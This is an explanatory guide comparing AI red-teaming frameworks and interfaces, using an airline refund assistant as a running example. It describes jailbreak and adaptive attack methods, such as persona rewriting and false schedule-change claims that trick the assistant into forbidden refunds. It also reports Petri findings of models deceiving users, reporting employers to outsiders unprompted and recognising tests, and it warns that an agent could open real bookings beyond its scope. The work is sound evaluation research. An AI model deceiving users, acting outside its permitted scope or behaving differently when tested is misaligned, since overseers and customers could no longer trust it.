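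None of these parts is an attacker, so the airline's testers would write the adaptive loop as a custom solver, which Inspect's documentation recommends for conversations that depend on earlier replies. They would also have to supply the attacker's instructions and any transforms, whereas PyRIT has ready-made versions of both. Inspect's more than 200 ready-made evaluations test behaviour and abilities such as coding and reasoning, but are unlikely to cover the airline's refund rules.

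Inspect's vocabulary can also mislead a red teamer. "Target" means the ideal answer or the guidance for grading, not the system under test. The standard scorers return "correct" or "incorrect", and these results are usually summarized as accuracy. The airline's testers would have to decide whether "correct" means that the attack worked or that the assistant resisted it. If two people on the team chose differently, an accuracy of 95% could mean either that the assistant resisted 95% of the attacks or that 95% of them worked.

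Inspect is stronger when the target can take actions. It can run tools inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment such as a Docker container, and its scorers can check the sandbox afterwards. Inspect can also copy files for each sample into the sandbox, so every goal could start with a fresh booking database. This would replace the reset code in the custom PyRIT target. The UK AI Security Institute classifies isolation by the tools a model can use, its access to the host computer and its access to the network. For the airline, network isolation would keep a manipulated assistant from contacting a real payment service. Testers can also limit the messages, tokens, time or money each sample uses.

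Testers can also save a run without scoring it, or score an old log again with a new scorer. If the airline found that its scorer had missed disclosures in German, it could correct the scorer and apply it to the saved conversations. But in an adaptive attack, the faulty scorer may already have changed what the attacker wrote or when it stopped, and rescoring can't undo that. A new check on the refund records would also work only if somebody had saved the records along with the conversation.

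An airline that mainly wants to try many known attacks on a chat assistant would therefore have less code to write with PyRIT. For an assistant that changes records and runs tools, Inspect provides more of the test environment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, examined PyRIT's support for testing AI agents in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026).

### What the code costs

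Nobody seems to have measured how long a test in either framework takes to write. One indication comes from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. It switched from its own framework to Inspect after a three-month trial, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. That announcement comes from Inspect's own developer, and the quotation is about the general features a framework supplies, so the airline would still have to write the parts that deal with bookings and refunds. The institute adds that serious evaluation needs infrastructure around the framework, including a place to run untrusted code and a way to audit calls to model providers, and that most teams build this from scratch.

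Testers then have to maintain this code. Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* lists 21 releases, from 0.1.0 to 1.1.0. Version 0.10.0 rewrote large parts of the package, and Microsoft promised to phase in later changes to classes and arguments. In an older version of Microsoft's *Prompt Targets*, the method that sends a message takes an argument called `prompt_request`. In Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_target.PromptTarget*, the same method takes `message`. A custom target written with the old argument would crash the program after the upgrade, which would at least alert the tester to the problem.

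A change in behaviour is harder to notice. Some targets can't accept a prepared conversation history. If a tester supplies one anyway, PyRIT stops with an error under one older setting. Microsoft planned to remove that setting in version 0.16.0, after which PyRIT would always add the history to the first message. The same program would then run without an error but send something different. Microsoft's list of releases goes from 0.13.0 to 1.0.0, so a tester can't use the planned version number to work out when the change took effect. The airline can avoid surprises by staying on one version of PyRIT and repeating a known test before it upgrades.

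The most serious drawback is that testers can make errors in their own code, many of which make the target look safe without producing an error message. For example, if the airline's target restored the database at the end of each conversation, before the scorer had read it, every refund would disappear and the attack success rate would be zero. The rate would also be too low if the refund system took a minute to record a refund and the scorer checked after a second. The same could happen if the test account's login expired and the assistant answered every message with a request to sign in.

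Errors can also come from the connection to a web application. Microsoft's reference pages show that PyRIT can extract the reply from a web response with a search pattern the tester supplies. If the pattern picks out a status field instead of the assistant's message, the scorer will receive "OK" 400 times and find no disclosures. Content filters can also make results misleading. According to Microsoft's *True/False Scorers*, PyRIT's refusal scorer counts a completely blocked reply as a refusal without consulting a model. This is reasonable if the filter also protects the live assistant, but misleading if it exists only in the test environment.

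Model-based scorers can fail in the same direction. The simplified example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers* returns "incorrect" when it can't find a grade in the grading model's answer. If "correct" means a successful attack, every garbled grade counts as a failed attack. A better option in Inspect is to mark the sample as unscored. Inspect leaves unscored samples out of the averages and reports how many there were. PyRIT can similarly return finished results with a list of goals whose attacks crashed, but the tester has to ask for this and then read the list. If 10 of the airline's 40 attacks crash and none of the others succeed, the correct result is no successes in 30 goals, not in 40.

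A tester can also easily let the target grade itself. Inspect's model-based scorers use the model under evaluation as the judge unless the tester names another, and Microsoft's example of `RedTeamingAttack` uses the same model as both target and judge. A model that fails to detect a harmful request may also fail to detect harm in its own answer, so the airline should choose a separate judge.

Testers can check a model-based scorer against human verdicts. Song describes a collection of several hundred replies that people graded for PyRIT, and a function that measures how closely a tester's scorer agrees with those grades. The replies cover general categories of harm, so the airline would have to grade some of its own to learn whether a scorer recognises a leaked itinerary. Testers can check the whole test more simply by issuing a forbidden refund by hand, confirming that the scorer reports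 it, and then running the full attack on a copy of the assistant instructed to approve every refund. If the success rate is still zero, the fault is almost certainly in the test.

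## What does a graphical interface add?

Programmers write the custom targets and scorers, but the airline's customer service staff know best how passengers argue about refunds. A graphical interface might let them test the assistant themselves, though what they can do depends on the interface's purpose. ViolentUTF helps people set up automated tests without code. CoPyRIT, the browser interface to PyRIT's library, is for attacks that a person carries out by hand. In PersonaTeaming Playground, a research prototype, a person and a language model write attacks together.

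### Automated tests without code

ViolentUTF combines PyRIT, garak and its own test module in one web interface. Nguyen's *Demo* (2025) presents it as a way for domain experts, ethicists and compliance officers to configure and run complex tests without programming. The platform uses one set of terms for the parts of a test, such as the model under test, the prompts, the converters and the "evaluators" that score the replies. Technical staff can also use it from a command line or from their own programs.

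The tester therefore still has to make most of the seven decisions, but doesn't need to write Python. The airline's refunds manager, for example, would still need to know what a converter does and which evaluator, if any, can tell a forbidden refund from a permitted one.

Nguyen argues that code-based tools exclude people who understand real-world harms. That is probably true, but the paper's demonstration doesn't show that ViolentUTF helps them take part, because it evaluated 21 language models and no users. OpenAI models helped write descriptions of imaginary employees who varied in how likely they were to follow their company's security rules. The 21 models then answered fixed multiple-choice questions about these employees. Even leading commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o, got only about 51% right. The scores give some indication of how well the models understood workplace psychology,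 but the test was closer to a benchmark than to an attack, since nobody was trying to make the models misbehave.

To test the claim, researchers would have to watch non-programmers use the interface. They could ask twenty refunds clerks to set up a test of the same assistant, then record how many finished without help and whether each test checked what the clerk had intended. Nguyen reports that ViolentUTF is in use on a flagship application at a large US government department, but does not say who operates it there or which failures they found.

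### Attacks by hand

In CoPyRIT's chat window, messages can include images, audio, video and documents if the target accepts them.

Branching is probably the most useful control. According to Microsoft, a tester can copy a conversation up to any reply and continue it differently. If the airline's assistant refuses a refund in its third reply, a customer-service specialist can go back to the second and try another story without repeating the opening. She can also send the same message from the same point several times to see whether a failure recurs.

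Branching copies the text of a conversation but not the state of the systems behind it. Suppose the assistant issues a refund and the specialist then branches from an earlier reply. The refund stays in the test database, so the assistant may behave differently in the copy. Like Crescendo, branching needs a target whose conversation history the tester can edit.

CoPyRIT also serves as a shared record. Every attack has two labels that nobody can remove, one for the person who ran it and one for the operation it belongs to. Testers can filter past attacks by these labels, by outcome or by converter. They can read a colleague's attack, but to continue it they must branch into a new one. If a tester has switched to a different target since the attack began, CoPyRIT blocks new messages so that the transcript doesn't mix replies from two systems. Some dashboards are mainly for recording tests. For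 example, Dreadnode's *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign* explains that the company's platform stores every test as an assessment for later review, however the tester started it.

Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, has a similar chat screen. It launched as an open beta in May 2024, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot Generative AI Testing Toolkit*. It was still in beta at version 0.7.6, according to the copy of its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Moonshot*. Its developers list compliance teams among the intended users.

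Moonshot differs from CoPyRIT mainly in that it can send one message to several systems at once. Each system's replies appear in a separate chat box, and AI Verify Foundation's *Red Teaming* recommends using fewer than five systems to keep the screen usable. The airline could send each message to its current assistant and the planned replacement, then compare the answers side by side.

The tester can write every message by hand, with two optional tools. A *prompt template* wraps the message in prepared text, and a *context strategy* adds some of the earlier conversation to it. Alternatively, as AI Verify Foundation's *(UI) How to Run Red Teaming* explains, the tester can load an *attack module*, which automatically generates more messages from a starting one. Each module sends a preset number of prompts, and the tester can't send anything else until it finishes. Some modules need access to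 GPT-4 to write the prompts.

Moonshot has metrics for its benchmarks, but its guides to the red-teaming screen don't describe an automatic scorer. The tester apparently has to read the replies and decide which are failures. For the refund goals, reading replies would be a poor substitute for checking the refund records.

Moonshot also has a visual interface but still requires code for some tasks. Installing it requires Python and Git, and the web interface also requires Node.js. It connects easily to models from well-known providers, but AI Verify Foundation tells testers with their own application on a custom server to write a connector. New attack modules also require code. The airline would therefore need a programmer before the specialist could send her first message. It would need one for CoPyRIT too, to register its custom target with an initialiser so that she could select it from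 the list.

### Writing attacks with a model

PersonaTeaming Playground gives the tester more help with wording. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that testers' backgrounds affect which failures they find. The tester writes a *persona*, a free-form description of a person, and selects *seed prompts*, which are existing harmful requests. A model then rewrites each seed as that person might put it. The tester can choose which parts of the persona to emphasise and how many rewrites each seed gets.

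The tester can edit the results, revise the persona and start again, or ask the model for ideas. At the airline, the specialist might describe a passenger who missed a funeral because of a cancelled connection, and choose a request to refund a non-refundable ticket as the seed. The model would supply the passenger's tone and excuses, and the specialist could correct anything a real passenger wouldn't say.

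Deng and colleagues also tested the rewriting method without human testers. They added personas to RainbowPlus, an existing program that rewrites prompts by category of risk and style of attack, and ran it against six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. RainbowPlus alone succeeded in 15.3% of attempts, averaged over the six models. With automatically generated personas of expert red-teamers, the rate was 22.3% and the prompts were slightly more varied. The highest average, 25.7%, came from a single persona the researchers wrote, a historian who disputes accepted accounts of the past.

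Personas of ordinary users were much less effective. The two that the researchers wrote, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, had success rates of 14.3% and 13.3%, below RainbowPlus alone. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes an attack more effective, while everyday details mainly make the prompts more varied. This fits the results, but the expert and ordinary personas differed in many ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of motive. Another limitation is that GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. These rates also measure the rewriting method, not what people achieve with the interface.

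### The study of 11 practitioners

For that, Deng and colleagues recruited 11 people who evaluate or red-team generative AI for a living. Each of them worked through three sessions while thinking aloud:

| Session | Length | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | About 10 minutes | Rewrote three seed prompts by hand |
| Taxonomy-based | About 10 minutes | Chose categories of risk and styles of attack from a menu, and a model rewrote the prompts |
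| Persona-based | About 30 minutes | Used the full Playground, with personas, editing and suggestions |

An interview of about ten minutes followed. All 11 participants said that the model had taken their personas in directions they wouldn't have thought of. They also edited prompts in response to its suggestions, although several used these for ideas when stuck and didn't follow them closely. One participant, P06, noticed that most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it. That would matter to the airline, whose specialist might test against a caricature of an angry passenger.

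The main numerical result is that participants who made more edits to the generated prompts tended to have more successful attacks ($r = 0.79$, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.94). Those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer ($r = -0.68$, interval −0.91 to −0.14). For example, P11 wrote four personas, made nine edits and had four successful attacks, while P03 wrote the most personas, made three edits and had no successes. Deng and colleagues conclude that working further on the generated prompts seems more productive than writing new personas.

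The correlations only weakly support that advice, though it may be right. Every edit gives the tester another chance to succeed. If each edit counts as one attempt and everyone succeeds at P11's rate of four in nine, a person who makes only three edits would have no successes about 17% of the time. P03 may have been no worse at editing than P11 and just tried less often. The causation could also run the other way, since a tester who gets a promising reply has a good reason to keep editing. And the two correlations aren't independent evidence, because time spent on personas leaves less of the half hour for editing.

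With 11 participants, a single person can change the result a lot, so an inconsistency about P03 matters. Deng and colleagues report that P03 had no successes, but elsewhere they write that P03 edited a prompt after a suggestion from the model and "successfully jailbroke the model". One of the two statements may give the wrong participant number, or the researchers may have counted successes in a way they don't explain. They also report only the numerical relationships that seemed robust and treat the rest of their findings as qualitative. Correlations selected this way from a small sample tend to look larger than they are. The researchers call their quantitative claims hypotheses for later work.

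Neither correlation compares the Playground with another way of working. The three sessions might have allowed such a comparison, but Deng and colleagues don't report the number of successful attacks in each. Even with those numbers, the comparison would be confounded, because all the participants took the sessions in the same order and the persona session was three times as long as either of the others. Before the persona session, participants had practised for 20 minutes and seen a menu of attack styles that some found instructive. They may also have been tired, which would have put the Playground at a disadvantage. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the order problem and recommend a controlled experiment.

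The favourable comments also need some caution, because the researchers recruited participants through their own professional network and asked them about the researchers' own tool. The participants were experienced red-teamers, so the study can't show whether the airline's specialist, who has never attacked a language model, would manage as well. Deng and colleagues think personas may help people without technical training, but leave that for future work.

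### Testers' exposure to harmful content

People who attack a model by hand have to read its output when an attack works. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research in which long red-teaming sessions caused testers distress and psychological harm, and they give protecting testers as one reason to automate. They warned their own participants about distressing content and let them pause or stop at any time.

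The study also suggests that writing personas about someone else might reduce the strain. Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona about themselves, and they were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when writing as "I" than when describing somebody else, which made them more willing to approach sensitive limits. P03 said that writing in the third person felt more like an experiment. P06 never wrote about themselves and preferred a fictional character.

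This evidence consists of a few comments and observations, and it doesn't measure distress. It also suggests that the way an interface asks for a persona could affect the results, since a form that begins with "I am" might lead to milder attacks than one that asks for a character. Deng and colleagues propose tools that let testers switch between the two, but warn that more distance from the persona may make the attacks less like the experience of real users.

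A chat interface can make exposure to harmful content worse in some respects. CoPyRIT displays images in the conversation and has players for audio and video. The safeguards in Microsoft's guide prevent mistakes with targets and records, but none blurs images or limits session length. In Moonshot, one successful message can produce several harmful replies at once. Automated tests spare people from writing attacks, but someone usually still has to read the worst replies, which the scorer flags.

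The airline's refund and booking goals are unlikely to upset anyone. But if the airline also tests whether the assistant can be provoked into racist abuse of a passenger, it shouldn't give that work to the customer-service specialist just because the interface is easy to use. A team could rotate such goals among volunteers and use CoPyRIT's operator labels to see who has already done many of them.

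### What the screen leaves out

A visual interface has to leave some settings off the screen, and users can easily forget them. CoPyRIT's list of targets shows the type of service, its web address and the model name, but not the temperature, which an initialiser may have set. A programmer would know where to find that setting, but two testers relying on the list could get different results from what looks like the same target.

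Moonshot's attack modules have a similar problem, because each test is limited to a preset number of prompts. If a module sends ten prompts and gets ten refusals, the screen will show ten refusals even if an eleventh prompt would have worked.

The menu also influences what people test. CSET, which surveyed 23 resources for red-teaming and related evaluation, warns that results can be misleading if a tool's *threat model*, its assumption about who causes the harm and how, doesn't match what the tester needs to know. CSET gives the example of a tool that tricks an office assistant into emailing confidential information, which doesn't fully represent the risk that the same assistant will destroy digital infrastructure without an attacker. In the airline's case, a menu full of jailbreaks might distract the specialist from honest passengers who get the wrong refund because they misremember their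 fare.

Scanners also have defaults that testers overlook, so none of this is unique to graphical interfaces. But a colleague can read and rerun a command or settings file, while a session of clicks leaves no comparable record unless the software saves one. CoPyRIT and Moonshot both save the conversations, which are good evidence that a failure happened. However, resuming a saved session only continues the old conversation, so it doesn't show whether the failure would happen again from the start.

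### From a conversation to a repeatable test

Suppose the customer-service specialist opens CoPyRIT and asks the assistant to refund a non-refundable ticket, and it refuses. She knows that the airline makes an exception when it has changed the flight time, and that passengers often falsely claim this. She branches from the reply before the refusal and mentions a schedule change that never happened. Two messages later, the assistant issues the refund without checking the timetable.

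No jailbreak was necessary, and a general-purpose scanner probably would not have tried this. But the airline has only one conversation so far, and the developers need a test they can run before and after fixing the failure.

Microsoft's guide to CoPyRIT describes no button that turns a conversation into a test. PyRIT can export its records, however, so suppose that the airline's programmers have added one. The conversation alone settles only part of what the test needs:

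| Decision | What the conversation supplies | What somebody has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The assistant that the specialist selected | Its version and settings, and a fresh booking database for each attempt |
| Goals | One example of the failure | A general statement of the failure |
| Attacks | Her messages, in order | An adaptive attack with the same goal |
| Transforms | None | Translations, if passengers write in other languages |
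| Scorer | Her own judgement | A check of the refund records |
| Budget and stopping rule | One attempt | A number of attempts and a limit on turns |
| Form of report | The transcript | The share of attempts that ended in a refund |

The simplest saved test resends the specialist's messages in the same order. Suppose the developers run it 20 times, restoring the database before each attempt, and the refund records show a forbidden refund in seven. They then know that the specialist wasn't just lucky. The attack success rate is 35%, although with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%.

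They change the assistant's instructions and rerun the test, and the assistant issues no refunds in 20 attempts. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because an assistant that still failed 10% of the time would get through 20 attempts without a failure about 12% of the time. The specialist adapted her messages to the assistant's replies when she wrote them, but the saved messages are now a static attack, so they may fail only because the new version replies differently.

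The airline should therefore save the goal as well as the messages. In Indicator's guide for beginners, testers turn successful attempts into "failure archetypes" before they run a more optimised attack. Here the archetype might be that the assistant issues a refund based on a claim about the flight that it could have checked but didn't. The specialist can write that sentence without knowing how to code, and an attacker model can then try invented cancellations, missed connections and changes of aircraft. She should also read some of the resulting conversations, because she is the most likely to notice when a passenger was owed a supposedly forbidden refund.

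Moonshot already offers a partial way to do this. Testers can build their own benchmark from a dataset, a metric and optional templates, then rerun it on each new version. But every item in the dataset pairs one input with one correct answer. That format would work if the assistant issued the refund in response to a single message. It doesn't suit the specialist's discovery, because the exchange took several messages and the clearest evidence is in the refund records.

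## Can an AI agent run the tests from a plain-language request?

In an agentic interface, the airline's specialist can describe a failure in a sentence, and an AI agent turns that description into a test. Dreadnode's agent picks from a large catalogue of known attacks. Anthropic's Petri uses one model to improvise a whole scenario to test another.

### From a request to a script

Dreadnode's agent runs in a terminal, a text window in which the operator types requests. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, it handles each request in four steps:

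1. It chooses an attack, sets the parameters and writes a Python script.
2. It runs the script and reports progress.
3. It reads the output files and summarises the results, including the attack success rate.
4. It registers the findings on Dreadnode's platform, where the operator can open the attack message and the reply behind each one.

The scripts draw on more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. After a run, the operator can ask for a change, such as a different attack on the same target, without explaining the test again. The agent can also recommend attacks. For an unfamiliar target, it might suggest Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an adaptive attack that tries several rewordings of a message and drops the unpromising ones.

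The operator must supply a target and a goal. The agent chooses the attacks, transforms, scorer and budget unless the request specifies them, and the platform largely determines the report's format. In Dreadnode's own examples, the operator specifies much more. The sample request in its *Quickstart* names the attack (TAP), the target, the goal, the maximum number of iterations, and the models that write the attacks and judge the replies. Someone who can write that request already knows what TAP is, so the agent mainly saves them from writing code.

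### Three routes to the same engine

Operators can also run Dreadnode's attacks from a command line or a Python library. The company recommends the agent for exploration, the command line for release pipelines and scheduled tests, and the library for custom targets. All three record findings in the same format, so the airline could explore with the agent and then put the equivalent command in its pipeline. Dreadnode says operators can reproduce the agent's results this way without loss. That is plausible for the settings but not for the conversations, because an attacker model may write different messages each time.

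Dreadnode advises operators to start with the Python library if the target is a custom agent or calls tools. The airline's assistant is such a target, so the airline would probably need a programmer before the specialist could use the plain-language route. Dreadnode's *Agentic Red Teaming Overview* explains that the platform scores these targets on their actions instead of their words, which suits the refund goals.

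### The Llama Scout case study

Dreadnode tested the agent on Meta's Llama Scout language model, and the operator wrote no code. The 68 goals came from Dreadnode's own datasets and covered harmful content and biased output. The agent used three adaptive attacks: TAP, Crescendo, and Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP), which refines prompts in a graph instead of a tree. It had five transform settings: two kinds of role-play framing, a change of language, base64 encoding, and no transform. Another model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

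In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 *trials*, the individual tries within an attack. It averaged about 43 trials a minute, far more than anyone could type. The 674 attacks cover about two-thirds of the 1,020 possible combinations of 68 goals, three attack types and five transform settings. The paper doesn't identify the combinations the agent left out, so its success rates for different transforms may not refer to the same goals.

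The paper's headline attack success rate is about 85%, but its table of outcomes lists 401 full successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. Those counts give a rate of 59.5%, or 62.5% counting partial successes.

The paper never defines the 85%. One caption gives it as the result of a single session with TAP, while the text reports success rates of 96% for TAP and 100% for the other two attacks. If attacks were counted the same way in all these rates, the overall rate couldn't be lower than 96%.

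The paper also reports 573 "findings", graded by severity. The critical findings alone equal 34% of all attacks. Adding high-severity findings raises the rate to 55%, adding medium raises it to 62%, and adding low raises it to 85%. The last figure matches the headline rate, but Dreadnode doesn't say whether it calculated the headline rate this way. If it did, at least 152 of the "successes" are attacks that the table of outcomes lists as refusals, because only 421 attacks succeeded even partially.

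A tool can avoid this confusion by stating its threshold. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for AI agents, states that its red-teaming scorer counts a score of 0.3 or higher as a successful attack by default. It notes that this includes partial engagement with the request and suggests 0.7 for operators who want to count only substantial failures. Dreadnode now shows the number of successful attacks beside the total for each type of attack, which makes the denominator visible.

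For Llama Scout, 59.5% of attacks is the better figure to quote because its numerator and denominator are both known. It still depends on a judge model's verdicts, which can be wrong. Dreadnode lets people correct those verdicts and then recalculates the rates.

### Do weeks become hours?

The three-hour figure is believable for one run. The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours is much less certain, because Dreadnode didn't time anyone running the same 68 goals by hand or with a framework. The researchers also work for the company that sells the platform, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

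The run time also excludes writing the goals and reading the results. Dreadnode already had a dataset of goals, while the airline would first have to write its 40 goals with someone who knows the fare rules. Reading the 401 full successes at two minutes each would then take a person more than 13 hours. The researchers say the run was short partly because it used few attacks and categories of harm. They expect a comprehensive test to take days, based on internal work for which they give no figures.

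Microsoft made a similar claim about PyRIT in 2024, when it reported that its Copilot exercise took hours instead of weeks. Dreadnode now lists PyRIT among the tools that take up weeks of operators' time. Both companies could be right, since Microsoft was comparing PyRIT with manual testing and Dreadnode is comparing its agent with writing code. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, the first author of Dreadnode's paper, also co-wrote the PyRIT paper, so his opinion of how long such code takes deserves some weight, though it isn't a measurement.

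### Petri

Petri tests how models behave, including whether they deceive users or cooperate with misuse. Anthropic built it on Inspect and released it in October 2025. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later gave control of Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer.

The operator writes a *seed instruction*, a plain-language description of a scenario and what to look for. As Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains, an *auditor* model then invents a user, writes the target's system prompt and defines its tools. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real code runs. After each reply, the auditor chooses its next move, and it can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A *judge* model reads the finished transcript and gives scores from 1 to 10,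 citing specific messages. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns.

With these defaults, Petri could test whether the underlying model tends to misuse an imaginary refund function, but it couldn't test the airline's real function. A programmer can connect a custom target instead, and an add-on called Dish tests a model inside the software it's deployed in, with its real tools.

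Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Anthropic was comparing its own models with its competitors' and found some signs that judges favoured models from their own family. Averaging over several judges reduces that bias but doesn't remove it.

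In testing, some models reported their employers to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. A fixed list of prompts would probably have missed this behavior unless its writer already suspected it.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models of the time. Petri's scores depend on how many seeds try to provoke a given behaviour, so they are useful mainly for ranking models against each other and can't be compared with Dreadnode's 59.5%.

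Petri also has a problem with realism, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible moves. The two changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3%. They also made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, so some models missed them, which can look like good behaviour in the scores.

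Giving the auditor real material also helps. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied real instructions, tool definitions and code in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, their "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. For the airline, this material would be the assistant's actual instructions and some real passenger messages with personal details removed. The messages matter because Petri's auditor doesn't write like a customer. In 2025, Anthropic found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a public collection of chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

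Anthropic's evidence on speed is modest but more concrete than Dreadnode's. Its researchers had spent more than an afternoon building one evaluation from scratch. A few months later they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes, though by then they already knew what they were building.

### How a delegated test goes wrong

An agent can misread the request. Anthropic ran experiments to test whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative. The auditor agent sometimes cast the target as an assistant that waits for orders, then asked leading questions about whether any authorities should know. Those transcripts looked relevant, but they tested whether the target would respond to hints.

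A short request also lets the agent run a different test each time. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes 160 audits that tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for deliberate code sabotage. The researchers ran each of 16 scenarios five times with a short seed and five times with a "blueprint" that specified the files, tools and simulated user in detail. With the short seeds, the auditor invented a new environment every time, so the five repeats were more like five different audits on the same topic. If one of the five had found a failure, reporting a 20% failure rate for the scenario would have been misleading.

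The blueprints made the repeats comparable and the flagged cases more informative. With the short seeds, many flagged cases happened because the auditor nudged the target towards sabotage. The auditor still did this occasionally with the blueprints, despite instructions in them not to. Neither version produced a clear case of sabotage, so the study can't show which is better at catching a real one.

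The agent may also choose a poor attack. Early versions of Petri's auditor answered refusals by repeating the request or pressing harder, although rolling back and trying something else usually worked better. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* calls a weak auditor model the most common cause of disappointing audits. The airline might not notice, because a clumsy attack and a safe assistant both produce refusals. Petri's judge therefore scores the audit too, including whether the auditor ran a valid scenario or got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises operators to check these scores first. The precaution seems justified, because when Gemini 2.5 Pro served as auditor in 2025, it mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time.

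Dreadnode's agent also produces a script, which the operator can inspect but may not read, because the interface is meant to spare people from dealing with code. The script can contain the same errors as a programmer's own test, such as resetting the booking database too early, and the agent then summarises the wrong result in fluent English. Without reading Python, the specialist can ask for a trial run on the copy of the assistant that approves every refund. A programmer should still read the script before the airline relies on it.

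Finally, the agent may act outside the permitted scope. Suppose the test copy of the assistant is still connected to the live booking system. An agent told to find a way into a stranger's booking might use that connection and open a real passenger's booking.

### Limits the operator must set

The operator needs limits that hold even when the agent makes a mistake, because an instruction to stay on the test system works only if the agent interprets and follows it correctly. How strict the limits should be depends on what the software can reach. Petri's fictional tools can't issue a refund, whereas a Dreadnode script sends messages to a real system. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* lists a command line and file editing among the real tools that a target may have.

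The airline should allow network connections to the test copy, the model providers and the service that stores the results. It should block everything else, especially live bookings, payments and outgoing email. The same restrictions should apply to the assistant under test.

**Accounts.** An agent can do whatever its passwords and keys permit. GitHub's description of agentic workflows therefore treats access tokens as capabilities that limit what each component can do to outside systems. The airline's agent needs a login that works only on fictitious bookings, and the scorer needs read-only access to the refund records. The test should also have its own account with the model provider. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, so a test that shared the live assistant's account could take customer service offline.

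**Spending.** An agent's choices can multiply the size of a test. If the agent chose three attacks and five transform settings, as in the Llama Scout study, the airline's 200 conversations would grow to 3,000, and the maximum of 6,000 model calls to 90,000. The operator should cap money, tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and time. An example from Docker caps one agent run at $0.50, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. When a run hits a cap, the report must list the goals the agent never reached, or the airline may mistake them for goals the assistant resisted.

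Operators can also require approval for some actions, for example by giving Petri an approval policy. In Dreadnode's terminal, the operator can interrupt the agent with the Escape key, but this helps only if someone is watching.

### A vague request and a precise one

Suppose the specialist types "Check that our support assistant is safe." A colleague who has read the test plan writes this instead:

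> Test the copy of the assistant on the test server. Try each of the 40 goals in the attached file five times, in English, without transforms. Adapt each conversation to the assistant's replies, and end it when it succeeds or after ten turns. Restore the booking database before every conversation. Count a refund goal as successful only if the refund records show the forbidden refund, and a disclosure goal only if a reply contains a planted booking reference. For each goal, report the successes and completed attempts, and list any attempts that crashed. Show me the script before you run it.

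The agent has to fill in something for both requests:

| Decision | Left open by the vague request | Left open by the precise request |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether to attack the model, the test copy or the live website | How to connect to the test copy |
| Goals | What "safe" means for an airline | Nothing, if the file is clear |
| Attacks | Everything | Which adaptive attack to use, and what its attacker model knows about the fare rules |
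| Transforms | Whether to use any, and which | Nothing |
| Scorer | What counts as a failure and how to detect it | How to look up the refund records |
| Budget and stopping rule | Attempts, turns and when to stop | What to do when a spending cap interrupts the test |
| Form of report | Which rate to give, and its denominator | Layout |

Given the vague request, the agent might default to general goals like those in the Llama Scout study. The specialist could get a reassuring report that the assistant refuses to write malware, with nothing about refunds. A good agent might ask her what she meant, but she can't count on that.

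The precise request doesn't specify what information the attacker gets, which matters because an attacker model without the fare rules may use ten turns on pleas for a refund when a false claim about a schedule change would have worked in three. The request also mistakenly counts only planted booking references as disclosures, so an agent that follows it exactly will miss leaked flight details.

Instead of writing all of this herself, the specialist could ask the agent for a plan that states its choice for each of the seven decisions, then correct the plan with a programmer before anything runs. She should still supply the first scenarios, because Anthropic found that the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying one a person had written. Her story about the schedule change would be a good start, and the agent could try it with other routes, fares and excuses.

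## How much expertise does each interface need?

The airline's specialist could describe a bad refund without writing code, but she needed years of experience with passengers to do it. A good test draws on that kind of expertise and three other kinds.

*Programming* is needed to connect the test to the assistant, restore the booking database between conversations and look up refunds. *Attack knowledge* is familiarity with the known ways to get past a model's refusals and a sense of which might work on a given target. *Field knowledge* is familiarity with the setting where the system will operate, which here means the fare rules, the exceptions and the stories passengers tell to get an exception. *Measurement judgement* is the ability to tell what a result shows, such as whether the scorer was right and whether 20 attempts are enough.

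Poor judgement about measurement is much harder to notice than a lack of programming skill, which shows up quickly because the tests don't run. A tester who misreads a success rate can still produce a finished report. Testers often lack field knowledge too, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most in-house red teamers have limited linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical knowledge.

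### Starting a test and designing a good one

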